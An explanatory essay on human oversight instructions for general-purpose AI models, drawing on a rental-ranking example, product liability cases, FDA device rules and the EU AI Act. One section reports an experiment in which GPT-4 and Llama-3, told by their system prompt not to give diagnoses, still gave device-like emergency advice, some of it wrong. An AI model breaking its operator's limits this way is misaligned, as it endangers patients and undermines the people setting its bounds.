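# Can developers of general-purpose AI models specify adequate human oversight for uses they cannot foresee?

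## What an oversight instruction is and when it is adequate

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The upstream developer trains the model and releases it or sells access to it. A downstream developer builds a product on a model it did not train. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work and may also be the downstream developer.

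An oversight instruction is a developer's statement to organisations that use its model about how humans must supervise that use. A common instruction requires human review, in which a person checks an output and can change or reject it before it takes effect. The developer writes the same instructions for all its customers, some of whom will use the model in ways the developer never considered.

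### From the developer to the person affected

One example is a tool that ranks applicants for rented housing. An upstream developer trains a language model. A software company pays for access, writes a prompt telling the model to compare applications and return them in order of preference, and sells the tool to landlords. A landlord uploads six applications for one flat and receives a ranked list, and the applicant in fourth place does not get the flat.

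The upstream developer controls the model's training, built-in safeguards and terms of sale, and knows how the model did in tests, but it knows nothing about the flat or the landlord. The software company chooses the prompt, the data the model receives and what appears on the landlord's screen. The landlord decides who reads the list, how long they spend on it and whether they may depart from it. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, concludes that a model's developer cannot directly ensure that a human takes part in each decision. Only the deployer, who controls the place where the system runs, can do that.

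The applicant may know the most about her case, for instance that a court dismissed the eviction claim on her record, but she has no control over the decision. She seldom knows who screened her application. TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024) reports a survey of more than 1,000 California renters in which only 3% could name a company that had screened their application, while 76% named their landlord or property manager.

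Real supply chains often involve more parties. Teichmann counts fine-tuners, who train an existing model further on their own data, as a separate group, and cloud companies resell access to models they did not make. AI systems for a single task seldom raise the problem in this form. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the purpose of these systems is clear from the start and that developer and deployer often design them together, so both can foresee the harm they might do.

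### Three meanings of "cannot foresee"

Sometimes the type of use is unknown because nobody at the upstream developer has thought of it. Wang and colleagues call many final uses of general-purpose models "hard, if not impossible, to foresee". Rental ranking is no longer unknown in this sense, since Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now lists it as a high-risk use. A high-risk use is one that a law or policy subjects to stricter conditions because errors can seriously harm people. A developer can cover uses it has not thought of by describing a whole class of them, such as any decision about a person's access to housing.

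In other cases, the developer knows the type of use but not its setting. It may know that landlords rank applicants with its model, but not whether the landlord is a couple with a spare basement or a company with thousands of flats, what local law lets them consider, or whether their screen shows the applications behind the ranking. This matters a great deal for oversight, because the setting determines who reviews the ranking, how much time they have and what information they see.

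Finally, a developer may know the use and the setting but not how the model will behave in them. Wang and colleagues argue that the complexity of these models makes specific outcomes hard to foresee even where the general field of use is predictable, and that fine-tuning and prompting change behaviour further. For example, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five current models, asking them to judge job applications, credit files and emergency patients. To compare demographic groups, they either changed only the applicant's name or balanced the groups across stronger and weaker profiles. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after statistical correction. But being listed first among four candidates improved a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places on average, which is at least comparable to the largest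 demographic effect they measured on rankings. The effect is small and comes from a single check, but a reviewer whose instructions mention only discrimination would not think to look for it. Vohra and Ravikiran did not test housing, so the maker of a rental tool would have to measure the effect again.

### How instructions travel

The usage policy formally covers more parties than any other channel. It sets the contractual rules for what customers may do with a model and under what conditions. Anthropic's policy covers people who use its own apps, businesses that build on Claude, customers who come through cloud providers and resellers, and end users of products that contain Claude. The policy applies alongside the commercial contract and other terms, and Anthropic commits to sending an email when it updates them. In the rental example, the software company would get that email, but the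 landlord probably would not, having no account with Anthropic.

A model card is a document that developers publish with a model. Teichmann says it covers the model's design and training data, intended uses, test results, known failures, and guidelines for safe use. The downstream developer uses it to write the documentation for its own product, so a landlord using that product reads the upstream developer's guidance second-hand, if at all.

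Technical documentation for programmers can include oversight instructions too. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that a human review outputs "wherever possible" before anyone uses them, and that the reviewer have the material needed to verify them, such as the original notes behind a summary. Intermediaries add their own instructions. Databricks, a data company through which customers can use OpenAI's models, lists conditions for certain uses in its *OpenAI high risk use case mitigation requirements* and makes the customer responsible for meeting them. One condition is that a human review any generated code before it goes into production.

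Unlike written instructions, settings inside a product take effect without anyone having to read them. The software company could design its tool to hide the ranking until the landlord has opened every application. An upstream developer has cruder controls, because it can block certain outputs but does not design the landlord's screen.

How much an upstream developer can do after the sale depends on how customers access the model. Many use an API (application programming interface), which carries their requests to the developer's servers and returns the answers, so the developer can inspect the traffic. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that the company sorts requests to its model GPT-5 by risk, emails a warning to organisations that repeatedly cross a high threshold, and cuts off their access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. With an open-weight model, anyone can download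 the model's files and run them on their own machines. A licence and a model card can accompany the files, but the developer cannot see requests or withdraw access.

API access lets a developer see less of the human oversight than this contrast suggests. When the landlord asks the model to rank six applicants, the developer can see the request and the answer, but not whether the landlord then read the applications.

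### Approving, monitoring and auditing

"Human oversight" can mean at least three activities. One is human review in the strict sense. In the rental example, a person could approve each ranking before the landlord acts on it. This can protect an individual applicant from a mistake, but it takes time for every ranking, and the reviewer sees only one list at a time.

A person could instead monitor the tool while it runs, with the power to stop it. This suits systems that act continuously. When Claude controls dangerous equipment without a human approving each action, Anthropic requires that a qualified person be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. A property company with hundreds of vacancies might likewise monitor the tool's rankings and suspend it after a run of strange results. This method depends on somebody noticing a problem before it does much damage.

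A periodic audit examines past decisions in bulk. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, suggests sampling decision logs at a fixed rate, for example 10%, and including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. Of the three activities, only an audit has much chance of finding an advantage of 0.11 places for whoever comes first on the list, because no single ranking would reveal it. By then, though, some applicants will have missed out on flats. An instruction to "keep a human in the loop" leaves the deployer to guess which activity the developer means. A rental tool probably needs both approval and audit.

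### The parts of a complete instruction

A complete instruction answers six questions. For approval of rental rankings, the answers might look like this.

| Part | A possible answer for the rental tool |
|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A member of the letting staff who knows the local rules and has had training on the tool |
| What do they review? | The ranking together with every application in it |
| When? | Before the landlord accepts or rejects anyone |
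| With what authority? | The reviewer may reorder or discard the ranking, and may suspend the tool |
| With what information? | The source records, the reasons for each placing, and the tool's known weaknesses |
| By what standard? | The landlord's written criteria, which applicants could read before they applied |

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) explains why authority and information need separate answers. It argues that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have four things: causal power, meaning a real ability to change the system or its effects; epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to see the risk and what would reduce it; self-control, which includes being able to keep their attention on the task; and fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk. Someone whose stop button does nothing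 lacks causal power, while someone who has a working button but cannot tell when to press it lacks epistemic access.

An instruction can give reviewers authority and require that they receive information. It can also protect their attention by limiting their workload. The EDPS recommends a maximum quota for each shift and no other duties during review. But an instruction can do little about people's intentions. A landlord who wants the flat let by Friday may treat the review as a formality, however well the developer words the requirement.

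### The four-part test

An oversight instruction is adequate if it reaches the people overseeing the use, makes clear to a competent person what to do, can be carried out in that setting, and can be checked. It must meet all four conditions, because even a clear instruction cannot protect anyone if those people never receive it.

An instruction's reach depends partly on how the developer defines its scope. Anthropic explained in its 2025 *Usage Policy Update* that its high-risk requirements, including human review, applied to outputs for consumers and not to dealings between businesses. Those requirements arguably would not have covered a ranking of rental applications that a software company sells to a landlord and that no applicant sees. Anthropic's current policy covers such rankings without that exception. It still exempts summaries and analysis that are not themselves the final recommendation,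 so a tool that only summarises applications may not require human review. A summary that leaves out an applicant's housing voucher could do much the same harm as a bad ranking. The instruction must also reach the people who do the work, which in the rental example depends on the software company passing it on.

Anthropic requires a qualified person to review the recommendation "meaningfully" before it leads to a decision, with authority to change it. Even if a letting agent receives this instruction, the agent still does not know what would make a ranking wrong. A standard that detailed has to come from a source closer to the use. *AI in the Racial Wealth Gap* (2026), by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a civil rights coalition, recommends that American landlords disregard arrests without convictions, ask the applicant for the court's judgment where a report shows an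 eviction filing, and prefer bank records of ability to pay over a minimum credit score. It also recommends that they publish their criteria before anyone applies and invite explanations at that stage, since few applicants have time to appeal later. An agent can apply these rules to a file. Other groups might choose different rules, and other countries have different laws. Anthropic lists eleven high-risk areas and could hardly write rules this specific for each of them in every country, but it could require landlords to have written criteria before using the tool.

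The evidence on whether landlords could carry out such a review is discouraging. TechEquity (2025) reports that 57.5% of landlords in its earlier California survey received screening reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation. Most such systems also supply a fuller report, but TechEquity found that landlords often rely more on the score. Shelterforce (2025), a housing publication, reports that many tools give only a score or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, with no reason. A reviewer who sees nothing else cannot check whether the result is right. More information does not guarantee better judgement either. In So's (2023) *Which Information Matters*, landlords who were shown simulated screening reports applied blanket policies. In a survey described in the National Consumer Law Center's *New Report Examines How Abuse and Bias in Tenant Screening Harm Renters*, lawyers, advocates and counsellors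 said that landlords ignored disputes over errors. These respondents mostly meet renters whose applications have gone badly, so their answers may overstate how common this is.

Mary Louis's case shows what a reviewer of a tenant-screening score needs. She had a housing voucher, a recommendation from her landlord of 17 years and a cosigner with a high credit score. The screening company SafeRent Solutions still scored her too low for the flat she had applied for, and she had to take a more expensive one. She and other renters sued, alleging that the system failed to account for vouchers, and SafeRent settled for $2.275 million, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI + Tenant Screening*. A reviewer could have let her the flat if they had her file, a rule about vouchers and authority to depart from the score. With only the score, they could not have known there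 was anything to correct. These findings cover screening tools of all kinds, probably few of which ran on general-purpose models, but a landlord who gets a ranking from such a model has the same problem.

It is hard to check whether someone has followed an instruction to "review meaningfully", because a careful reviewer and a careless one can both return the ranking unchanged. An instruction to record the reviewer's name, each change and the reason for it at least creates something to inspect, and EDPS recommends recording and analysing every override. But a year without overrides may mean that the rankings were good or that nobody looked. EDPS therefore also recommends planting errors from time to time, where this harms nobody, and measuring whether the operators catch them. A landlord with one flat will not organise such tests, but the software company could, by slipping a fictitious application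 with an obvious mistake into a practice list. An upstream developer could make these tests a condition of access. For an open-weight model, the developer can write the same condition into the licence, but it may never learn that the rental tool exists.

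## How product law treats makers who cannot see the final use

Makers of solvents, steel tube and plastics also sell to customers whose finished products they never see. Long before general-purpose AI, courts and regulators worked out rules for these makers on who must warn whom and who pays after an injury. The rules are not evidence that warnings or reviews prevent injuries, since a court can find a warning adequate without any evidence of how many people read it. The reasoning behind the rules carries over to AI more than the rules themselves do, because judges and regulators explained why a duty should fall on one company in a supply chain and not another.

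### Intended use

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software generally counts as a device only if it is intended for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Section 801.4 of the federal regulations, *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), bases intended use on "objective intent", so a maker's disclaimer is not necessarily enough to escape regulation. FDA can infer this intent from the company's labels, advertising and other statements, the product's design, and the circumstances in which the company distributes it.

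What a company knows about how its product is used also counts, up to a point, in deciding the product's intended use. Doctors may use an authorised device for a purpose that FDA has not authorised, a practice known as off-label use. Under section 801.4, a firm does not "intend" such a use solely because it knows that health care providers do this. But that protection covers only devices that FDA has approved, cleared or exempted from prior notification, and a general-purpose model is usually none of these. On the rule's wording, a developer whose model receives thousands of questions about symptoms could not rely on the protection. FDA has so far taken a milder view, writing in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (FDA, 2024) that companies generally do not intend such models for use as devices, and that the firms adapting them may create applications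 that are devices.

Section 801.4 also requires a reseller who intends a different use from the supplier's to provide new labelling for it. The neighbouring rule, *Medical devices; adequate directions for use* (eCFR), helps to explain why. Directions are adequate if a layperson can follow them to use the device safely and for its intended purposes, so nobody can write or judge them before someone has chosen a purpose. In the same way, a company that sells a general-purpose model as a diagnostic aid takes over writing the directions.

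This division of labour suits a supply chain in which one company chooses a product's purpose and the product is then used only for that purpose. FDA's 2024 paper acknowledges that uncertainty about the limits of a generative model's output can make the intended use hard to determine, and the device therefore hard to classify. People also disagree about what a developer intends. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the intended uses of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, already include diagnosis from symptoms and that FDA should regulate it. EU law has the same difficulty with its concept of "intended purpose". Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace the concept to product safety law and point out that OpenAI's GPT-3 had no such purpose.

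### Medical advice from models that disclaim it

Many developers state that their models are not for medical advice. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether a model can be held to such a limit. They used 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's open-weight Llama-3. They first told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office, that FDA had not authorised it, and that it must therefore not give a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency. The researchers then asked for advice on preventive care, next for help with an emergency such as cardiac arrest or sepsis, and finally pleaded for help as an intern who did not know what to do. They ran this sequence five times in each of five clinical settings, giving 25 answers per model for each type of request.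 In a further round, they added 48 examples of permitted and forbidden advice from FDA's guidance.

Every final answer on preventive care stayed within the limit, although Llama-3 sometimes displayed a forbidden recommendation before replacing it with a refusal. The other requests had different results.

| Share of answers with device-like advice | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency, short prompt | 100% | 52% |
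| Emergency, prompt with 48 examples | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea, short prompt | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea, prompt with 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

Any bystander could follow some of this advice, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose, but other treatments, such as intravenous antibiotics, require a clinician. Weissman and colleagues judged all of the advice clinically appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with their own examples, in which Llama-3 suggested aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, neither of which aspirin treats.

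The experiment is small, both models are now old, and better prompts or a separate filter might have worked. It still shows a weakness in the doctrine, because a developer's declared use is a poor guide to what people will have to supervise. An infusion pump performs the function its maker built into it, whereas these models often performed a different function despite clear written instructions to stay within one.

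### Software that a clinician can check

In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the definition of a device. FDA explains the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the full text of which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace of a heart monitor.
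- It works with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The last condition makes the possibility of human review part of a legal test. To support that review, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, the data the tool requires, how the maker developed and validated it, and its results in clinical studies. It also recommends that each output show what is missing or unusual in the patient's data. A company that sells kidney specialists a tool for comparing treatments can provide all of this information. The developer of a general-purpose model can describe its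 training and general test results, but has no patient group to identify or clinical validation to report until someone chooses a use.

FDA still treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as a device, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check the basis of a recommendation. Urgency also increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. The emergency advice in the Weissman experiment would therefore still count as device-like today. But FDA has relaxed one part of the 2022 guidance that Weissman and colleagues used. The law firm Covington explains in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA will not enforce device requirements against a tool that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. Software that advises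 patients directly still meets the definition of a device, though FDA does not enforce its rules against some of it.

The guidance is not binding. FDA says it bases its recommendations about review on its experience evaluating such software. That experience is weaker evidence than a trial of whether clinicians who receive this information catch more errors.

For products built on generative models, FDA has so far published only a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, in August 2026. It invited comments until 19 October and received hundreds, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Under the paper's approach, the device manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished product as set up for its real users, not just the underlying model. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI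 devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes FDA's concern that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual tests. FDA is therefore considering an approach closer to how doctors are examined, with tests of competence followed by checks in clinical settings.

A manufacturer may know little about the model inside its product. The law firm Hall Render notes in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) that the model can affect when the product refuses a request, but the developer keeps the details secret. FDA has suggested a voluntary file that the developer would submit in confidence and that device makers could cite. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the file could list known failures in health care and include a commitment to announce updates. FDA asks what would make such a file useful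 when developers have "limited incentive to disclose". An upstream developer would have less to do for this file than for an oversight instruction, because it would report facts about the model and leave the design of the oversight to a company that knows the use. Generic advice would count for little, since in FDA's view adding "talk to your doctor" to an answer does not make it less directive.

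UpDoc's insulin app shows how far a company may have to narrow a model's role before it can specify the oversight. In June 2026, UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it calls the first medical software with language models that talk to patients, as the law firm McGuireWoods reports in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). The app guides patients through changes to their insulin dose. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the patient's doctor defines the treatment plan, a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, and the language model only handles the conversation. Because the model decides so little, UpDoc can tell the doctor exactly what to supervise.

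### Makers of components

American courts have divided responsibility in a similar way in injury cases. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) summarizes case law and binds only courts that have adopted it, since its publisher, the American Law Institute, is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 5, the seller of a component is liable if the component is itself defective and the defect causes the harm. The seller is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Otherwise the duty falls on the company that designed the finished product. A broader rule would require every supplier of screws or resin to become an expert in its customers' businesses and review their designs.

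The case closest to general-purpose AI concerns Teflon, which DuPont sold to Vitek, a small firm that used it in jaw implants. The implants broke down in patients' bodies, and patients sued DuPont. DuPont had told Vitek that it made no medical grades of Teflon and that Vitek must rely on its own medical judgement. A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont in *In re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1996), reasoning that Teflon had many safe uses and that the fault lay in the implant's design. A developer whose usage policy leaves medical uses to the customer's own experts would want courts to treat it the same way.

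The comparison is weakest on whether the component itself is sound. DuPont could list Teflon's properties on a data sheet, and those properties were the same for every customer. Wang and colleagues argue that models have no equivalent. Testers can compare a task-specific system's outputs with known correct answers in a bounded field, but a general-purpose model has no single task to test against. Developers therefore measure broad capabilities, which are often a poor guide to performance in a particular job. If a hospital's software passes on a drug dose that the model invented, the model's developer can blame the hospital's choice of tool and the software company can blame the model, and there is no agreed specification to settle the dispute.

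The other half of the rule fits better. A developer that only sells access to its model resembles DuPont. One whose engineers help a hospital write the prompts and decide when a nurse must approve an output may well have taken a substantial part in the design. According to the Restatement's commentary, technical advice about a component does not by itself amount to substantial participation, so general guidance on human review should be safe to publish. Still, the rule gives a cautious developer a reason not to help individual customers design their oversight, where its knowledge of the model's failures might do the most good.

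### Warning an expert instead of the user

Drug makers in the United States can usually meet their duty to warn by warning the prescribing doctor. This learned-intermediary rule assumes that the doctor weighs the risks for each patient. The rule did not apply in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), where a baby in Texas developed polio after a nurse at a public clinic gave the child Wyeth's oral vaccine without a doctor's assessment. Wyeth had reason to know that clinics worked this way. The appeals court held that a warning to professionals was not enough, because no professional had made the individual judgement the rule depends on.

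The sophisticated-user rule removes the duty to warn trained people of dangers they should already know. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a certified air-conditioning technician sued because a refrigerant gave off toxic gas when he heated it. The California Supreme Court ruled against him because technicians with his training could be expected to know of the danger. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the same court held that a supplier may rely on a knowledgeable buyer to warn end users, but only if that reliance is both actual and reasonable.

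Only some uses of a general-purpose model involve an expert intermediary. A hospital doctor who edits a draft letter comes close to being one, but a landlord with one flat does not, and a person asking a chatbot about chest pain has no intermediary at all. Even experts may lack some of the knowledge they need. Recruiters understand job applications, but they would not learn from their training that a model slightly favours the candidate listed first, as Vohra and Ravikiran found, and an update could change the effect. A developer could hardly argue that its users should already know of this danger. A developer relying on the *Webb* rule would also have to show why it expected the software company to pass its instructions on, which is difficult if it never asked.

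### Foreseeable misuse, and warnings as a substitute for design

A maker cannot limit its responsibility to the uses it recommends. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a man who had been drinking drove a Mercury Cougar at more than 100 miles per hour, and a tyre that was not safe above 85 came apart. The appeals court held Ford, the car's maker, liable for an inadequate warning. Ford had marketed the car for its high performance and could expect some buyers to drive it that fast. The rule covers misuse that the maker should expect, because the maker is usually better placed than the victim to foresee it and act on it.

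Whether a use of a general-purpose model counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes that use. A developer that lists tenant screening as a high-risk use has acknowledged in writing that it expects it. If a use is not listed, an injured person can argue that a company selling a model for almost any task should expect it to be used that way. The developer can answer that nobody could have warned of this particular failure. Both arguments are plausible, and the older cases do not decide between them because they involved products such as cars, which can be misused in only a limited number of ways.

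Product law also holds that a warning does not excuse a maker that could reasonably have designed the hazard out. In *Uloth v. City Tank* (1978), the compacting panel of a garbage truck caught a worker's foot. The highest court of Massachusetts held that the maker had a duty to consider a safer design even though the danger was obvious. The Restatement's commentary explains that warnings may fail to reach users, and that users may be inattentive or lack the motivation to follow them. An instruction to review every one of a model's outputs can fail for the same reasons.

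If courts apply this principle to AI, a developer that could have blocked a dangerous output at reasonable cost will not avoid liability by having told customers to check. But a refuse truck's hazard is fixed and a guard over the panel protects everyone, whereas a model that refuses all questions about drug doses protects a confused patient but fails a pharmacist. The downstream developer can often add a narrower safeguard, as UpDoc did, and this is a reason to expect more safety by design from the downstream developer and less from the upstream one.

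### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

American claimants and AI companies still dispute whether a model is a "product" under these rules. EU legislation has settled much of that question. Directive 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. Software is a product under the new rules, whether it runs on the buyer's machine or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness.

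Member states have until the same date to write these rules into national law. A directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, so in a country without the new law, a person injured by a model would generally have to sue under the old rules. Judges would interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as they could.

The directive's definition of a component includes intangible items, so a model inside a medical app can qualify. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the product's maker if the component made the product defective and the product's maker controlled how it was integrated. This resembles the American rule, except that the component maker, to avoid liability, must prove that the defect came from the product's design or from instructions the product's maker gave it. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court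 can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after the sale. Under the directive's preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Companies also cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to injured people. If a developer instructed that a human must review all medical outputs, a court would therefore consider that instruction along with other facts, and it would not block a patient's claim.

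The directive covers a narrower range of harms, including death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. Discrimination or purely financial loss alone does not support a claim. A patient who takes a wrong dose because of a defective model may have a claim, but an applicant who loses a flat because of a faulty ranking would have to rely on other laws.

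## What AI laws require model developers to tell their customers

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets duties that companies must meet before they sell a product. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design human oversight, but does not require this of providers of general-purpose models. A system is a working product, such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool, while a general-purpose model is a component that needs at least an interface before it becomes a system. The provider is the company that puts either one on the market under its own name, so OpenAI is the provider of both its GPT models and ChatGPT.

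### Purpose and foreseeable misuse

A stand-alone system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas such as education, employment, essential services and policing. The list is exhaustive, although the European Commission reviews it every year and can add to it. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Under the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider must assess whether the system is high-risk before it goes on sale.

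Private letting is not on the list of high-risk uses, so a tool that ranks applicants for a flat would be high-risk only if it fell under another heading, most plausibly the evaluation of creditworthiness. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the Commission interprets creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay for services or meet credit obligations. That definition might cover a tool that predicts whether a tenant will pay the rent.

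Article 3(13) of the EU AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must consider such misuse in their risk management, instructions and oversight design. But foreseeable misuse does not by itself make a system high-risk. If a chatbot is not high-risk, these requirements do not oblige its provider to plan for employers who use it to rank job candidates, even if the provider expects some to do so.

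Legislators set stricter rules for sexual images. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, bans systems intended to produce intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material, if the provider has no reasonable safeguards. The preamble's examples of safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs, detecting abuse and restricting usage. The safeguards as a whole must demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, so a usage restriction in the terms of service would hardly be enough by itself.

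### What providers of high-risk systems must specify

Article 13 requires instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. They must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, how to interpret its output, and the human oversight measures.

Article 14 concerns the design of the system itself, which must let people oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

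- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the system's instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider's oversight instructions therefore legally bind the deployer even if the two have no contract. An upstream developer's usage policy does not bind a landlord or employer in this way if they never agreed to it.

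These articles cover most of what a complete oversight instruction should include, but they do not specify how long a review should take or what standard the reviewer should apply. The Act sets a specific procedure mainly for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

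Technical standards should eventually add detail, and a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing, reports that they had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. The others were still in development.

### What model providers must hand over

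The duties of model providers are in Article 53. They must give companies that want to build the model into a system enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is intended to perform and the types of system it can go into;
- the acceptable use policy and the licence;
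- the release date and how the provider distributes the model;
- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the technical means of integration, including instructions for use;
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected and prepared it.

This list includes neither human oversight nor test results. A downstream developer that builds a recruitment tool must meet Article 14, and to do so it would want to know how often the model misreads a CV or favours the candidate listed first. It could argue that it cannot understand the model's "limitations" without these figures. The provider could answer that it has supplied everything listed in the annex, and that Article 53 also protects its trade secrets.

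The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, includes a form for meeting these duties. The form has fields for the acceptable use policy and for intended uses, where the provider may instead describe the uses it restricts or prohibits, but none for how people should supervise the model's outputs. Signatories also promise to answer downstream developers' requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days. These answers may be more useful than the form, because a downstream developer that has already chosen a use can ask about it.

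The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it in 2025, while Meta declined and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which does not contain the form. Following the Code does not create a presumption of compliance, as following a harmonised standard would. Providers of free and open-source models need not supply the documentation unless the model poses a "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers from the most capable models. Other providers must supply it only to companies that build systems, so an employer who just uses a recruitment tool has no right to see it.

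Article 25(4) comes closer to requiring help with oversight. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. The exemption for open-source components explicitly excludes general-purpose models, which implies that the duty covers them. A recruitment software company could use the provision to ask for test results on CVs, although a small customer may have little power to negotiate the agreement's terms.

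### How legislators argued over general-purpose AI

The Act could have required more of general-purpose AI providers. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed that general-purpose systems should meet the high-risk requirements, including human oversight, if customers might use them for high-risk purposes. The Commission was to work out how to adapt these requirements. A provider could avoid them by excluding every high-risk use in its instructions, but only if it did so in good faith and did not have sufficient reason to expect misuse.

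The legal scholars Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer argued in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023) that the proposal demanded too much, because a provider would have to analyse the risks of practically every possible use, most of which would never happen. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, warned in an April 2023 policy brief that the exclusion would let developers shed their responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. The duties would then fall on smaller companies that lacked both the access and the resources to deal with faults in the model.

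Both criticisms have merit. A provider that took the requirements seriously could not have designed detailed oversight for hiring, credit, exam marking and border control all at once. That would have given almost every provider a motive to use the exclusion.

In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed separate rules for models. These would have required developers to test their models, reduce foreseeable risks, and give downstream companies documentation and intelligible instructions. In November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct and model cards instead of binding rules. In December, negotiators agreed to keep binding documentation duties for models but drop the Council's plan to extend the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems as a group. They also dropped the Council's general exclusion clause, although a narrower version survives in Article 25.

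### A general product with high-risk uses

The dispute over disclaimers has since returned in the Commission's draft guidelines. Paragraph 12 covers systems with many purposes, including general-purpose ones. If a provider presents such a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The whole system would then be high-risk. A bare exclusion in the terms of service would not help a provider whose examples or marketing promote the excluded use. Any limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all of the provider's materials, including its usage policy.

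This resembles the American approach to medical devices, in which a maker's disclaimer does not outweigh its other statements and conduct.

DLA Piper also describes a different reading, in which the user of a product like ChatGPT defines its intended purpose by choosing a specific use. A user who chooses a high-risk use may then take on the provider's duties. The firm thinks the draft largely confirms this reading, but acknowledges that paragraph 12 in effect creates a presumption against broadly marketed products and "may set a high bar" for rebutting it. Many providers name recruitment or legal research among the uses of their products.

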